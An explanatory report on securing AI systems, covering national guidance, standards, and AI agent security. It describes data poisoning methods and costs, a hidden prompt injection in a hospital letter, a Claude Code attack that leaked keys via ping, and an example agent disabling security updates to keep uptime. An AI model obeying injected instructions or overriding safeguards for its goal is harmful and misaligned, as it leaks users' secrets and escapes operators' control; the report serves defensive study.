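# Securing AI systems in deployment: government guidance, the security of AI agents, and international standards

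## What it means to secure an AI system

AI security deals with attacks on AI systems, meaning the models, their data and the software around them. It has the same aims as information security in general: confidentiality (only authorised people can read something), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (it works when its users need it). ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, describes AI security as a subset of cyber security. Ordinary measures such as patching servers, controlling who can log in and keeping backups therefore still apply, in addition to measures specific to AI.

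AI systems need security measures of their own because a machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the examples. An engineer who finds a flaw in a conventional program can usually locate the faulty lines and correct them, but no line of code contains the rule a model has learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the new ways to attack these systems to their reliance on data and statistics. An attacker can tamper with the training examples, craft an input that causes the model to make an error, or query the model until its answers reveal something about the training data. These attacks can succeed even if the surrounding software has no bugs.

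### Safety, attack and defence

AI safety covers harm that AI systems cause through error, through misuse or by pursuing something their makers did not intend. Safety work starts from that harm, which may involve no adversary, while security work starts by considering who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want.

AI security and AI safety overlap when someone uses an AI system to harm other people. If a user persuades a chatbot to provide weapon instructions it would normally refuse to give, the user has defeated a protective measure, which is a security failure, and the harm falls on third parties, which is a safety concern. Vassilev and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "misuse violations", in their scheme for generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). Their scheme for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, has no such category.

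Attackers and defenders also use AI as a tool, and news about "AI and cyber security" is often about that use. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft of guidelines for organisations, separates these subjects into three focus areas, which a NIST presentation describes as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI. A bank secures AI when it guards its loan-scoring model against tampering. It uses AI to protect itself when it buys a model that scans network traffic for intruders, and it protects itself from AI when it trains staff to recognise machine-written phishing emails. NIST draws the areas as overlapping circles. The bank's traffic scanner, for example, belongs to the first two, because it defends the network but is also an AI system that an intruder could fool to get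 past the defence.

### Three cases at the boundary

An intruder who copies the weights of a commercial model from the developer's servers has caused a security incident by any definition, because an attacker has breached the confidentiality of an asset. The method may be ordinary, such as a stolen password, but the value of the file is particular to AI. Whoever holds the weights has the product of the whole training effort and can run the model out of the developer's sight and with its safeguards removed. ETSI therefore requires proportionate protection wherever weights could be confidential. Publishing the weights gives up their confidentiality, but their integrity still matters because people who download the model need to know that nobody altered it on the way. To let them check, ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the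 file changes.

A poisoned training set is harder to recognise, and it need not involve a break-in. Developers gather much of their data from the public web, where an attacker can plant material and wait for a scraper to collect it. The trained model then misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears, and this can look like poor quality from the outside. It is a security matter because someone deliberately damaged the integrity of the data. An operator who sees only the misbehaviour may be unable to tell whether an attack caused it. ETSI lists both poisoning and data drift (a gradual change in the data that a system meets) as possible causes of unexpected behaviour. It also accepts that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, so that they can check later whether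 a reported attack affected their data.

In the last case, a shop's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a refund, and nobody has tampered with anything. Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws such as inaccuracy out of their catalogue because the failures they cause do not involve an adversary. The customer may still lose money, but the remedies lie in testing, product quality and consumer law. If the chatbot had taken its advice from a web page where somebody had hidden instructions, the same wrong answer would be the result of an attack, because the classification depends on the cause of the failure, not the size of the harm.

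This boundary is useful but not sharp. Information security has long dealt with accidents too, since a careless deletion destroys a file as thoroughly as a malicious one, and ETSI requires designs that withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" as well as attacks. AI agents, in which a model acts through tools, blur the boundary further because an agent with real permissions can leak or delete data through its own mistake.

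### The assets, from training data to logs

A customer-service assistant shows much of what needs protecting in an AI system. Its developer trains a model on data that may contain personal or commercial secrets and that shapes everything the model does later. Training produces the model's weights. The shop that deploys the model then writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that sets the assistant's tone, rules and task. An outsider who can read the system prompt learns the rules the shop relies on, and one who can change it controls the assistant for every customer.

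When a customer sends a message, the software around the model assembles the context, which is the material the model uses to produce its next answer. The context includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched, such as the returns policy or the customer's order. It often holds private information, and parts of it may come from strangers.

The assistant may also have tools, such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund, so a bad answer can lead to an action. To use these tools, the software needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove to other systems that it may act), and a thief who obtains them can often bypass the model. Finally, the system keeps logs of what users asked and what it did. Investigators depend on these logs after an incident, so an attacker has reason to alter them. An attacker may also want to steal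 them because they hold customers' private messages in one place.

These assets depend on one another. A shop can guard its model weights perfectly and still lose its customer records through a tool with excessive access. ETSI therefore requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them.

### The main attacks

In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds malicious data to a training set to change how the model performs or behaves. In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use so that it produces the wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues cite vision systems that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs, and altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the opposite lane.

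*Model theft* means obtaining a copy of a model without permission, either by taking its weights file or by sending the model many queries and building an imitation from the answers. Researchers usually call the second method *model extraction*. Limits on how fast a customer can query a model make extraction slower and more expensive.

Other attacks use the finished model to extract information about its training data. In *model inversion*, the attacker analyses the model's outputs to infer sensitive information about the data. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries only to establish whether a particular record was in the training set. That alone can be a serious disclosure. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

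*Prompt injection* is the use of text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so the term describes how an attack begins without specifying what the attacker does next.

The attacks that matter depend on the system. The same catalogue lists evasion only under predictive AI, prompt injection only under generative AI, and poisoning and membership inference under both. Chatbots get most of the public attention, but Vassilev and colleagues observed in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial applications.

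### Guidance, standards and law

Advice on all this comes in documents that look alike and differ greatly in force. The main kinds are these:

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | National cyber agencies, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC); NIST | The NCSC's guidelines for secure AI system development, 2023 | Advice |
| Code of practice | A government, usually after consultation | The UK's code for the cyber security of AI | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |
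| Technical specification | A standards body's technical committee | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | Voluntary, with numbered requirements |
| European standard (EN) | ETSI, CEN or CENELEC | ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | Voluntary for companies; national standards bodies have to adopt it |
| International standard | ISO and IEC, through committees of national delegates | ISO/IEC 27090, October 2026 | Voluntary; countries may adopt it |
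| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the European Commission's request | Standards in support of the EU's AI Act | Voluntary, but following it gives a presumption of conformity with the law |
| Law | Legislatures | The EU's AI Act, 2024 | Binding |

ISO and IEC are the worldwide standards organisations for industry and for electrical technology, and they publish jointly on computing. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. ETSI, which began in telecommunications, is the third body that can issue European standards. NIST is a US government institute and is not part of any of these organisations. Its publications are influential well beyond the United States, though Vassilev and colleagues include the usual notice that their guidance is voluntary, creates no legal requirement or defence, and lacks the force of law.

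A text can move from one row of the table to another, as ETSI's baseline requirements for AI did. ETSI first issued them as a technical specification in April 2025. It then put them through its approval procedure for European standards between 8 September and 8 December that year, and published the result as EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. The standard's definition of "end-users" still mentions "the voluntary Code", meaning the British code of practice from which the specification was developed.

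In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct citation. A company that claims to meet EN 304 223 has to satisfy every "shall" that applies to it. Other companies do not have to follow the standard unless a customer or a law requires it. A European standard becomes a harmonised one only if the Commission requests it in support of a particular law and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard counts towards compliance with that law only after it has been cited.

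Voluntary texts can still have legal and commercial consequences. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the US law firm Arnold & Porter, describes several ways this could happen with the safety commitments that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Buyers may copy the commitments into contracts and procurement terms. Courts may come to treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires, insurers may take them into account, and legislators often base binding rules on prevailing practice. A company that publicly promises to follow such a text and then does not may face action for deceptive conduct. A security standard can take effect in the same ways, so a supplier may be bound by one that no legislature has passed.

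### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies do not have to change regulations, contracts or other documents they had already issued. Hindustan Times reprinted the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

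In the order, "Super Intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in the existing US statute, which is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The name is easy to misunderstand because researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine that surpasses human intellect in every domain. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, describes the new name as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

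NIST has renamed its projects accordingly. On 20 October 2026, its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), a project to adapt the government's catalogue of security controls to AI, became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). One of its planned parts, which concerns ordinary predictive models, is now called "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI". On its site, NIST now calls the profile with the three focus areas the *Cyber SI Profile*, but the December 2025 draft keeps its original title. A search for these documents therefore needs to include both the old and new names.

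The definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", but Arnold & Porter point out that only Congress can enact one. "AI" remains the usual term outside the US executive branch, and this report uses it except in titles and quotations.

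## What national guidance asks for, from design to operation

Official advice on AI security is usually organized by the stages of a system's life, from design to daily operation. This structure comes from the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Britain's NCSC first published them on 27 November 2023 (ACSC, 2023) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 16 other countries, including Germany, France, Japan, Singapore and Nigeria. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributing companies.

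The guidelines have four parts: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The agencies aligned them closely with existing guidance for conventional software, including NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, so much of the content is familiar to any IT department.

Two later documents, both numbered version 1.0, add detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (15 April 2024) with six partner agencies, mainly for owners of US national security systems and for defence contractors. It expands the last two stages for organisations that run a system somebody else developed. NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025) covers the data that organisations use to train and operate AI.

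### Design

The design stage of the 2023 guidelines from NCSC and its partners starts with staff awareness, so that leaders understand the threats to AI and developers know how to write secure code. It also calls for an organisation to be confident that AI is the right way to do the task. According to the guidelines, a simple, transparent model may have advantages over a large one because staff can interpret its outputs when debugging or auditing it.

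The organisation also models the threats to the system by working out who might attack it, what they could reach, and what would happen to users and the wider public if the AI component misbehaved. Threat modelling is ordinary security practice, but for an AI system the organisation also considers attacks such as poisoning and model theft, and whether sensitive training data makes the system a more attractive target.

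If the model can trigger actions, such as amending files or sending output to other systems, the designers restrict which actions it can take. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a user or program has only the permissions required for its task. Least privilege does not stop prompt injection, but it limits what an attacker gains from an injection. The designers also give users no more detail in the outputs than they need. This measure is specific to AI, because details such as precise confidence scores help an attacker trying to copy a model through its answers.

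The guidelines are primarily for "providers", meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. NCSC and its partners also give providers most of the responsibility for security, because customers seldom have the visibility or expertise to assess the risks themselves. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers that they are accepting it and advise them how to use the component securely. The UK later wrote a code of practice that divides these duties more finely.

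### Development

Few organisations build every part of an AI system, so guidance for the development stage is largely about the supply chain. The NCSC and its partners advise treating imported model weights as untrusted third-party code. Weights are only numbers, but some file formats for storing them can also carry instructions that a computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker who publishes such a file can take over the machine that opens it. The usual defence is to scan the file and open it in an isolated environment.

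The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the model file as soon as training ends, and the recipient computes the hash again and compares the two to detect substitution or tampering. A digital signature also shows who issued the file. Software distributors have used both methods for decades. These methods confirm that the file is the one the developer released, but they don't show how the developer trained it. A model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) will therefore pass the check if the backdoor was already there when the file was hashed or signed.

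Protection against poisoning therefore has to begin with the data. NSA and its partners recommend that organisations record where each item of data came from and what has happened to it since. Although poisoning is particular to machine learning, the tools they suggest are ordinary: a signed database to which users can add entries but not silently change old ones, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find out which models were trained on it.

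The same guidance uses research from 2023 to explain how cheap poisoning can be. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and the pictures stay on other people's sites. If a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures. People who download the collection afterwards receive different data from what its curators saw, so researchers call this *split-view poisoning*. NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. The remedy is for curators to publish a hash of every item and for downloaders to discard anything that does not match.

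Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page shortly before the snapshot, so that the change is copied before an editor removes it. This is *frontrunning poisoning*, and the research found that it could affect as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Hashes do not help, because the malicious edit is part of the official copy. The agencies suggest copying the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them. They concede that reviewers may miss a subtle change that looks harmless to a person but affects a model.

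Data that a developer gathers by crawling the open web has no curator and no original version to compare it with. NSA and its partners suggest trusting an item of such data, such as a picture and its caption, only if it appears on many separate sites. An organisation that lacks the resources for such checks should avoid web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust in it. The agencies call cleaning the training data of the largest models "a best-effort endeavor" and decline to prescribe a method.

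### Deployment and operation

Most of the advice on systems that are ready for use comes from the 2024 deployment guidance. The table lists its main measures and the data guidance's advice on drift.

| Measure | Attack or failure it answers | Ordinary practice or specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off container or virtual machine), behind a firewall that permits only listed connections | Malicious code in a model file; an intruder who tries to move on to the rest of the network | Ordinary |
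| Require multifactor authentication, and separate administrators from users | Stolen passwords; unauthorised changes | Ordinary |
| Encrypt the weights, store them apart, and require two people for access | Model theft | Ordinary methods for an asset particular to AI |
| Return only the data that a query needs | Model inversion | Specific to AI |
| Check and clean all input | Malformed data; prompt injection | Ordinary for malformed data, specific to AI for prompt injection |
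| Log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors | Intrusions; repeated queries that probe the model | Ordinary, with new things to record |
| Patch software and hardware | Known vulnerabilities | Ordinary |
| Repeat the full evaluation when the model changes | New errors or weaknesses | Specific to AI |
| Keep an earlier version ready to restore | A faulty or compromised update | Ordinary |
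| Compare current inputs with the training data | Data drift; some poisoning | Specific to AI |

The table's balance reflects the agencies' view that an AI model is software and needs the same protection as other software. NSA and its partners recommend that the person accountable for an organisation's cyber security also be accountable for its AI security. Otherwise a data science team may set up a powerful server that the security staff have never examined.

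NSA and its partners suggest unusually strong protection for model weights. It includes two-person control, in which nobody can open the weight store alone, to guard against insiders as well as thieves. They also suggest physical measures, such as disabling communication hardware that the storage machine does not need.

Conventional software has long checked its input, for example by rejecting a date that contains letters. There is no comparable rule for rejecting a sentence that manipulates a language model, because the sentence may be correct English. NSA and its partners therefore claim only that validation reduces the risk.

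Logs help investigators after an incident and let staff notice an attack in progress, for instance when one user sends thousands of almost identical queries. NCSC and its partners treat logs as sensitive data and ask providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. NSA and its partners recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter, especially of log data.

NCSC and its partners want automatic updates by default in every product. This is good advice for a web browser, but a new version of a model can behave differently on any input, including ones the old version handled well. Their guidelines therefore also ask developers to treat a major update as a new version and let customers try it first. NSA and its partners want the operator to run a full evaluation before a new model goes into service. In practice, the operator can let the surrounding software update automatically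 and hold back the model until it passes the tests.

### A hospital with a downloaded model

The 2024 deployment guidance is for organisations that run a model developed elsewhere on their own premises or in a private cloud. For example, a hospital might summarise referral letters with an open-weight language model, one whose weights the developer has published, so that the letters never leave its own servers. The guidance does not apply to a hospital that uses a service somebody else deploys.

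The hospital first considers what could go wrong, such as a summary omitting an allergy or the letters leaking. It then decides that the software may read incoming letters and write summaries but may not change patient records or send messages.

The IT department then compares the downloaded file's hash with the one the developer published, and it prefers a file format that stores only numbers. It scans the file for malicious code and first runs the model on a test machine with no connection to patient data. NSA and its partners recommend this delay before a downloaded model enters the main network. These steps protect the hospital against altered files and hidden programs.

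These measures do not protect the hospital against a developer who trained on poisoned data. For that, the guidance relies on the developer's cooperation, which the hospital may not get. The deployment guidance says the operator should require a threat model from the system's primary developer. In the data guidance, NSA and its partners want developers of large general-purpose models to certify that their training data contained nothing known to be compromised. A hospital that downloads a free model usually has no contract with the developer and little power to demand either document. When these assurances are missing, the agencies advise caution, which for the hospital means testing the model thoroughly on letters like its own.

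How the hospital should guard the weights depends on whether it fine-tunes the model (trains it further). Anybody can download the original weights, so there is little point in keeping them secret. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on several thousand of its own letters, the new weights may reveal information about the patients in those letters through membership inference or model inversion, so they need encryption and restricted access. The hospital can reduce the risk by replacing names and other identifying details before training. NSA and its partners also advise giving outputs the same classification as inputs, so the summaries need the same protection as the letters.

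The hospital deploys the model in a sandbox and gives only authorised staff access to it. A letter then arrives containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe the patient as an emergency. Software that cleans the input might remove the instruction, but the hospital cannot count on it. The permissions the hospital set at the beginning matter more, because they prevent the model from booking an operating theatre. The model can still produce a misleading summary, but a doctor can check it against the letter.

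Some months later the summaries begin to contain strange laboratory values. NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb that gradual changes suggest data drift and abrupt, dramatic ones suggest an attack. The staff trace the problem to an outside laboratory that had started reporting results in different units. The change happened overnight, but it is still drift, and the agencies give a switch from miles to kilometres as an example of a cause. An attacker could also poison data slowly. The rule helps the hospital decide what to investigate first, but staff still have to look at the inputs to find the cause. For healthcare, the guidance recommends analysing the input data directly and continuously monitoring the model's performance, so that staff can correct drift before it affects patients.

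When the developer releases an improved version, the hospital runs it on a fixed set of test letters before switching over. It keeps the old model in case the new one fails.

### Differences between countries

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, supplied all the authors of the 2024 and 2025 documents. Other countries that signed the 2023 guidelines have since written their own, with different readers and priorities. (China did not sign, and has standards of its own.)

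Singapore has stayed closest to the life-cycle scheme. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published two documents in 2024. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes the *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* as giving principles and the *Companion Guide* as offering practical measures that organisations may consider. The law firm CMS's *Singapore’s Cyber Security Agency issues security guidelines for AI systems* highlights familiar attacks from the *Guidelines*: poisoning, evasion, and queries that expose sensitive data. The main difference from the 2023 guidelines, which are mainly for providers, is that CSA writes for system owners, the organisations that put AI to use. Singapore has in turn influenced UK guidance, since the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes the *Companion Guide* among its references.

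Singapore was also early to draft guidance on AI agents. AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), from the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, commented on a draft addendum about agents on 30 December 2025, months before the Five Eyes agencies published their own guide in May 2026. CSA's page on the addendum, dated 17 June 2026, still presents it as a text for public consultation. The addendum supplements the 2024 documents, so the owner of an agent is expected to read all three.

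France and Germany have concentrated on the architecture of systems built around large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) presents a joint paper by ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, and the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. *Zero trust* is an approach to security in which no user, device or program is trusted merely because it is inside the network. The NSA recommends it too, largely to contain intruders. The French and German agencies also apply this approach to the LLM system itself. They want organisations to limit its access rights, make its decision-making transparent, and have people supervise critical decisions.

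The paper was already out by August 2025, although ANSSI's page is dated 12 May 2026. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported on it on 12 August 2025 and named the French data protection authority, CNIL, as the BSI's co-author, whereas ANSSI's page names ANSSI.

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* covers the architecture of an LLM system. It leaves out data quality and model performance, which take up much of the American data guidance, so a French organisation that wants advice on poisoned training data has to look elsewhere. The guide also excludes privacy and ethics as outside the agency's expertise, and refers readers to other bodies, including CNIL and NIST.

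Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* describes practical advice for organisations that operate a ready-made language model. The BSI recommends secure prompts, filtering, zero trust and monitoring for anomalies. It counts prompt injection as a kind of evasion, while NIST's catalogue treats the two separately and lists evasion only for predictive models. An "evasion attack" may therefore be a malicious email in a German document and an altered road sign in an American one.

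Japan signed the 2023 guidelines through its national cyber security centre and a secretariat of its Cabinet Office. In February 2024 it founded an AI Safety Institute, whose early guides explain how to evaluate AI systems and red-team them (test them by simulating attacks). These guides describe in detail an activity that the 2023 guidelines cover in a sentence. Besides security, they cover safety questions such as harmful output, which the 2023 guidelines leave out of scope.

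### AI in factories and public utilities

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* adapts the advice to the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from five other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands. In this document, "safety" means physical safety. A dam or a water treatment plant can injure people when its controls fail, whether or not an attacker caused the failure.

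The four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. The second includes a business case, which again raises the question of whether AI is needed, with more at stake.

CISA and its partners sort possible uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and the company's business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models are typically used at the lower levels, for example to spot early signs of a failing machine, while language models are typically used at the business levels, often on data exported from the plant. An attacker who compromises a language model in the business network still has to cross several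 network boundaries to reach plant equipment such as a valve.

Many of the risks the agencies list can arise without an attacker. A model may grow less accurate after a plant changes its production process. False alarms may distract operators or shut down equipment unnecessarily. Operators who rely on the model for years may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Training can also create a security risk, because a company that gathers its sensor data in one place to train a good model gives an intruder a detailed picture of the plant.

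### Whether the lists help

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the 2023 guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts. The repetition is a minor fault, since many AI systems depend on ordinary servers and passwords. A more serious complaint is that the lists seldom show which measures should come first, and a small hospital cannot introduce two-person control, signed databases and continuous monitoring in the same month.

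NCSC and its partners rank risks, though not security measures. They ask organisations to treat AI security risks as critical where a compromise could cause physical harm, serious business losses or a leak of confidential data. Both they and NSA point out that the right measures depend on how a system is used and who is likely to attack it, which makes a single order of priority hard to defend. For example, theft of the model is the main concern for the owner of a secret model, but not for a hospital using a public one.

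The deployment guidance also ends with eight "particularly important measures", among them reviewing the source of models, validating the system before deployment and limiting access to the weights. They are not ranked, and some are very broad, such as hardening and updating the IT environment. Elsewhere, NSA and its partners mark many measures with a reference to CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections against the most common and damaging threats. An organisation could reasonably start with the marked measures, but most of them are ordinary ones such as multifactor authentication and logging. Adversarial testing and the checking of prompts are not marked, so the references give little help in choosing among the AI-specific measures.

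There is even less evidence that the measures work. The data guidance says how much poisoning attacks cost but gives no figures for how much poisoning its countermeasures prevent. On audits and penetration tests, NSA and its partners cite, among other sources, a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Neither the 2023 guidelines nor the deployment guidance reports how many organisations follow the advice, or whether those that do suffer fewer incidents. Security Affairs reports that the German measures make attacks more expensive and reduce the damage but do not guarantee immunity. The same is plausibly true of most of the advice, though this claim rests more on experience with conventional software than on measurements of AI systems.

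## Why an AI agent is harder to secure than conventional software

The hospital in the previous section limited the damage its model could do by allowing it only to write summaries. An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, without step-by-step human direction. Its operator cannot restrict it as tightly as the hospital did, because the agent needs some power to change things.

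### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies list an agent's parts in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The central part is a model, usually an LLM, which interprets the situation and decides what to do next. It acts through tools, such as a function that sends email or runs a command. External data sources, such as web search or a company's files, supply information, and memory keeps some of it for later. A planning workflow breaks the goal into steps. Conventional software called the *harness* connects these parts. It supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces its limits.

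Suppose a customer of an online shop complains about a missing parcel. A chatbot can explain how to claim a refund, and a person then decides whether to do so. An agent told to resolve the complaint can look up the order, read the courier's tracking page, conclude that the parcel is lost, send a replacement and write to the customer. A survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), describes this as a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. A model without this loop gives one response to one prompt.

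Scripted automation also acts without a person, often with wide permissions. For example, a script might resend every parcel that is ten days late. Its author wrote each step, so a reviewer can read the script and list everything it can do. An agent, however, receives only a goal, often a vague one, and works out the steps itself. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of the task.

Many products fall between conventional software and AI agents. If a script uses a model to sort complaints into five categories and then follows fixed rules for each category, a reviewer can list every action the system can take. Such a system avoids most of the difficulties of agents, although the model may put a complaint in the wrong category.

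### What conventional security assumes

Conventional security assumes that a program's code determines in advance what it does. An Android developer, for example, chooses from permissions that the operating system offers, and a reviewer can inspect the app's code to see why it needs each one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no fixed program to inspect, because it in effect puts together a new one for each task.

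Engineers also rely on keeping instructions separate from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that it never runs an attacker's data as a program. Databases have a similar safeguard that treats whatever a visitor types into a form as text, not a command. An LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no such barrier between them, and prompt injection exploits this.

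Whoever sets a program's permissions must know in advance which functions the program has. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their work. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The right permissions depend on the task, so nobody can set them when installing the agent. By the time the task changes, the agent may have read text from strangers, which could mislead a system that bases new permissions on everything the agent has read.

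Even when the right permissions are clear, the software may have no good place to enforce them. A browser agent works by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, which show what each click would do.

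The last assumption is that engineers can reproduce a fault by repeating the input that caused it, then patch the code and confirm that the fault is gone. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in its context or changes in its surroundings. Training the model against a bad action makes that action less likely but does not rule it out.

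Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the problem using a guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. They therefore doubt that a model can serve as the component that enforces security. ASD's ACSC and its partners nevertheless recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. Such a checker may catch many errors, but the same arithmetic applies to it, and an attacker may find wording that gets past both agents.

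The security principles that still apply to AI agents are those that never relied on the program behaving well. An operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted, so it limits each one's access and checks its requests from outside. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations propose treating the model the same way. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who might fall for a phishing email. An agent's protections should hold even if an attacker controls the model, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its user does.

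The researchers who propose treating the model as untrusted analysed eleven attacks on real agents, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran *ping*, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. The attacker hid instructions in a code file, directing the agent to read secret keys and ping a computer whose name contained them. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker. It is hard to stop a model from following such instructions, but the exemption for *ping* is an ordinary fault in the harness that a developer can patch.

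The researchers found that all eleven attacks involved a failure to control where information went, and at least six involved excessive permissions. Because they chose the cases and classified them afterward, the analysis shows that old principles apply to agents but doesn't establish that an agent built on them would still be useful. They also concede that the problem of translating a user's wishes into exact rules is unsolved. Software outside the model can enforce a rule reliably, but it cannot check whether the rule is the one the user needed.

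### The Five Eyes guide

ASD's ACSC wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They published it on 1 May 2026 for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Mondaq's legal summary, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, describes it as the first Five Eyes guidance specifically on agents, with more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages.

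The guide deals mainly with agents based on LLMs. It covers attacks on them and also harm that arises from their own behaviour, so its scope is wider than that of the 2023 guidelines. The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

| Risk group | What can go wrong | An example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity. | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings, not only those of the user it serves. |
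| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for instance by adding outside components without checking their access. | The system checks a permission only at start-up, and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval. |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it. | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. |
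| Structural | The connections between agents, tools and outside services spread a fault. | One agent produces a false result, and the agents that receive it accept it as true. |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why something happened or who is responsible for it. | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their scattered logs do not show which one caused the error. |

A single incident can involve several of these groups. Excessive access makes the other four worse, which may be why the agencies put privilege first and illustrate it with a long scenario about a procurement agent.

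Appendix A lists eighteen security measures, grouped under design and development, that an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. They include strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job is finished, checks on suppliers, threat modelling, and an incident response plan that staff test regularly. Nearly all of them would suit conventional software, such as a payroll system, equally well. One exception is that designers should make the system transparent enough for staff to detect signs of deception.

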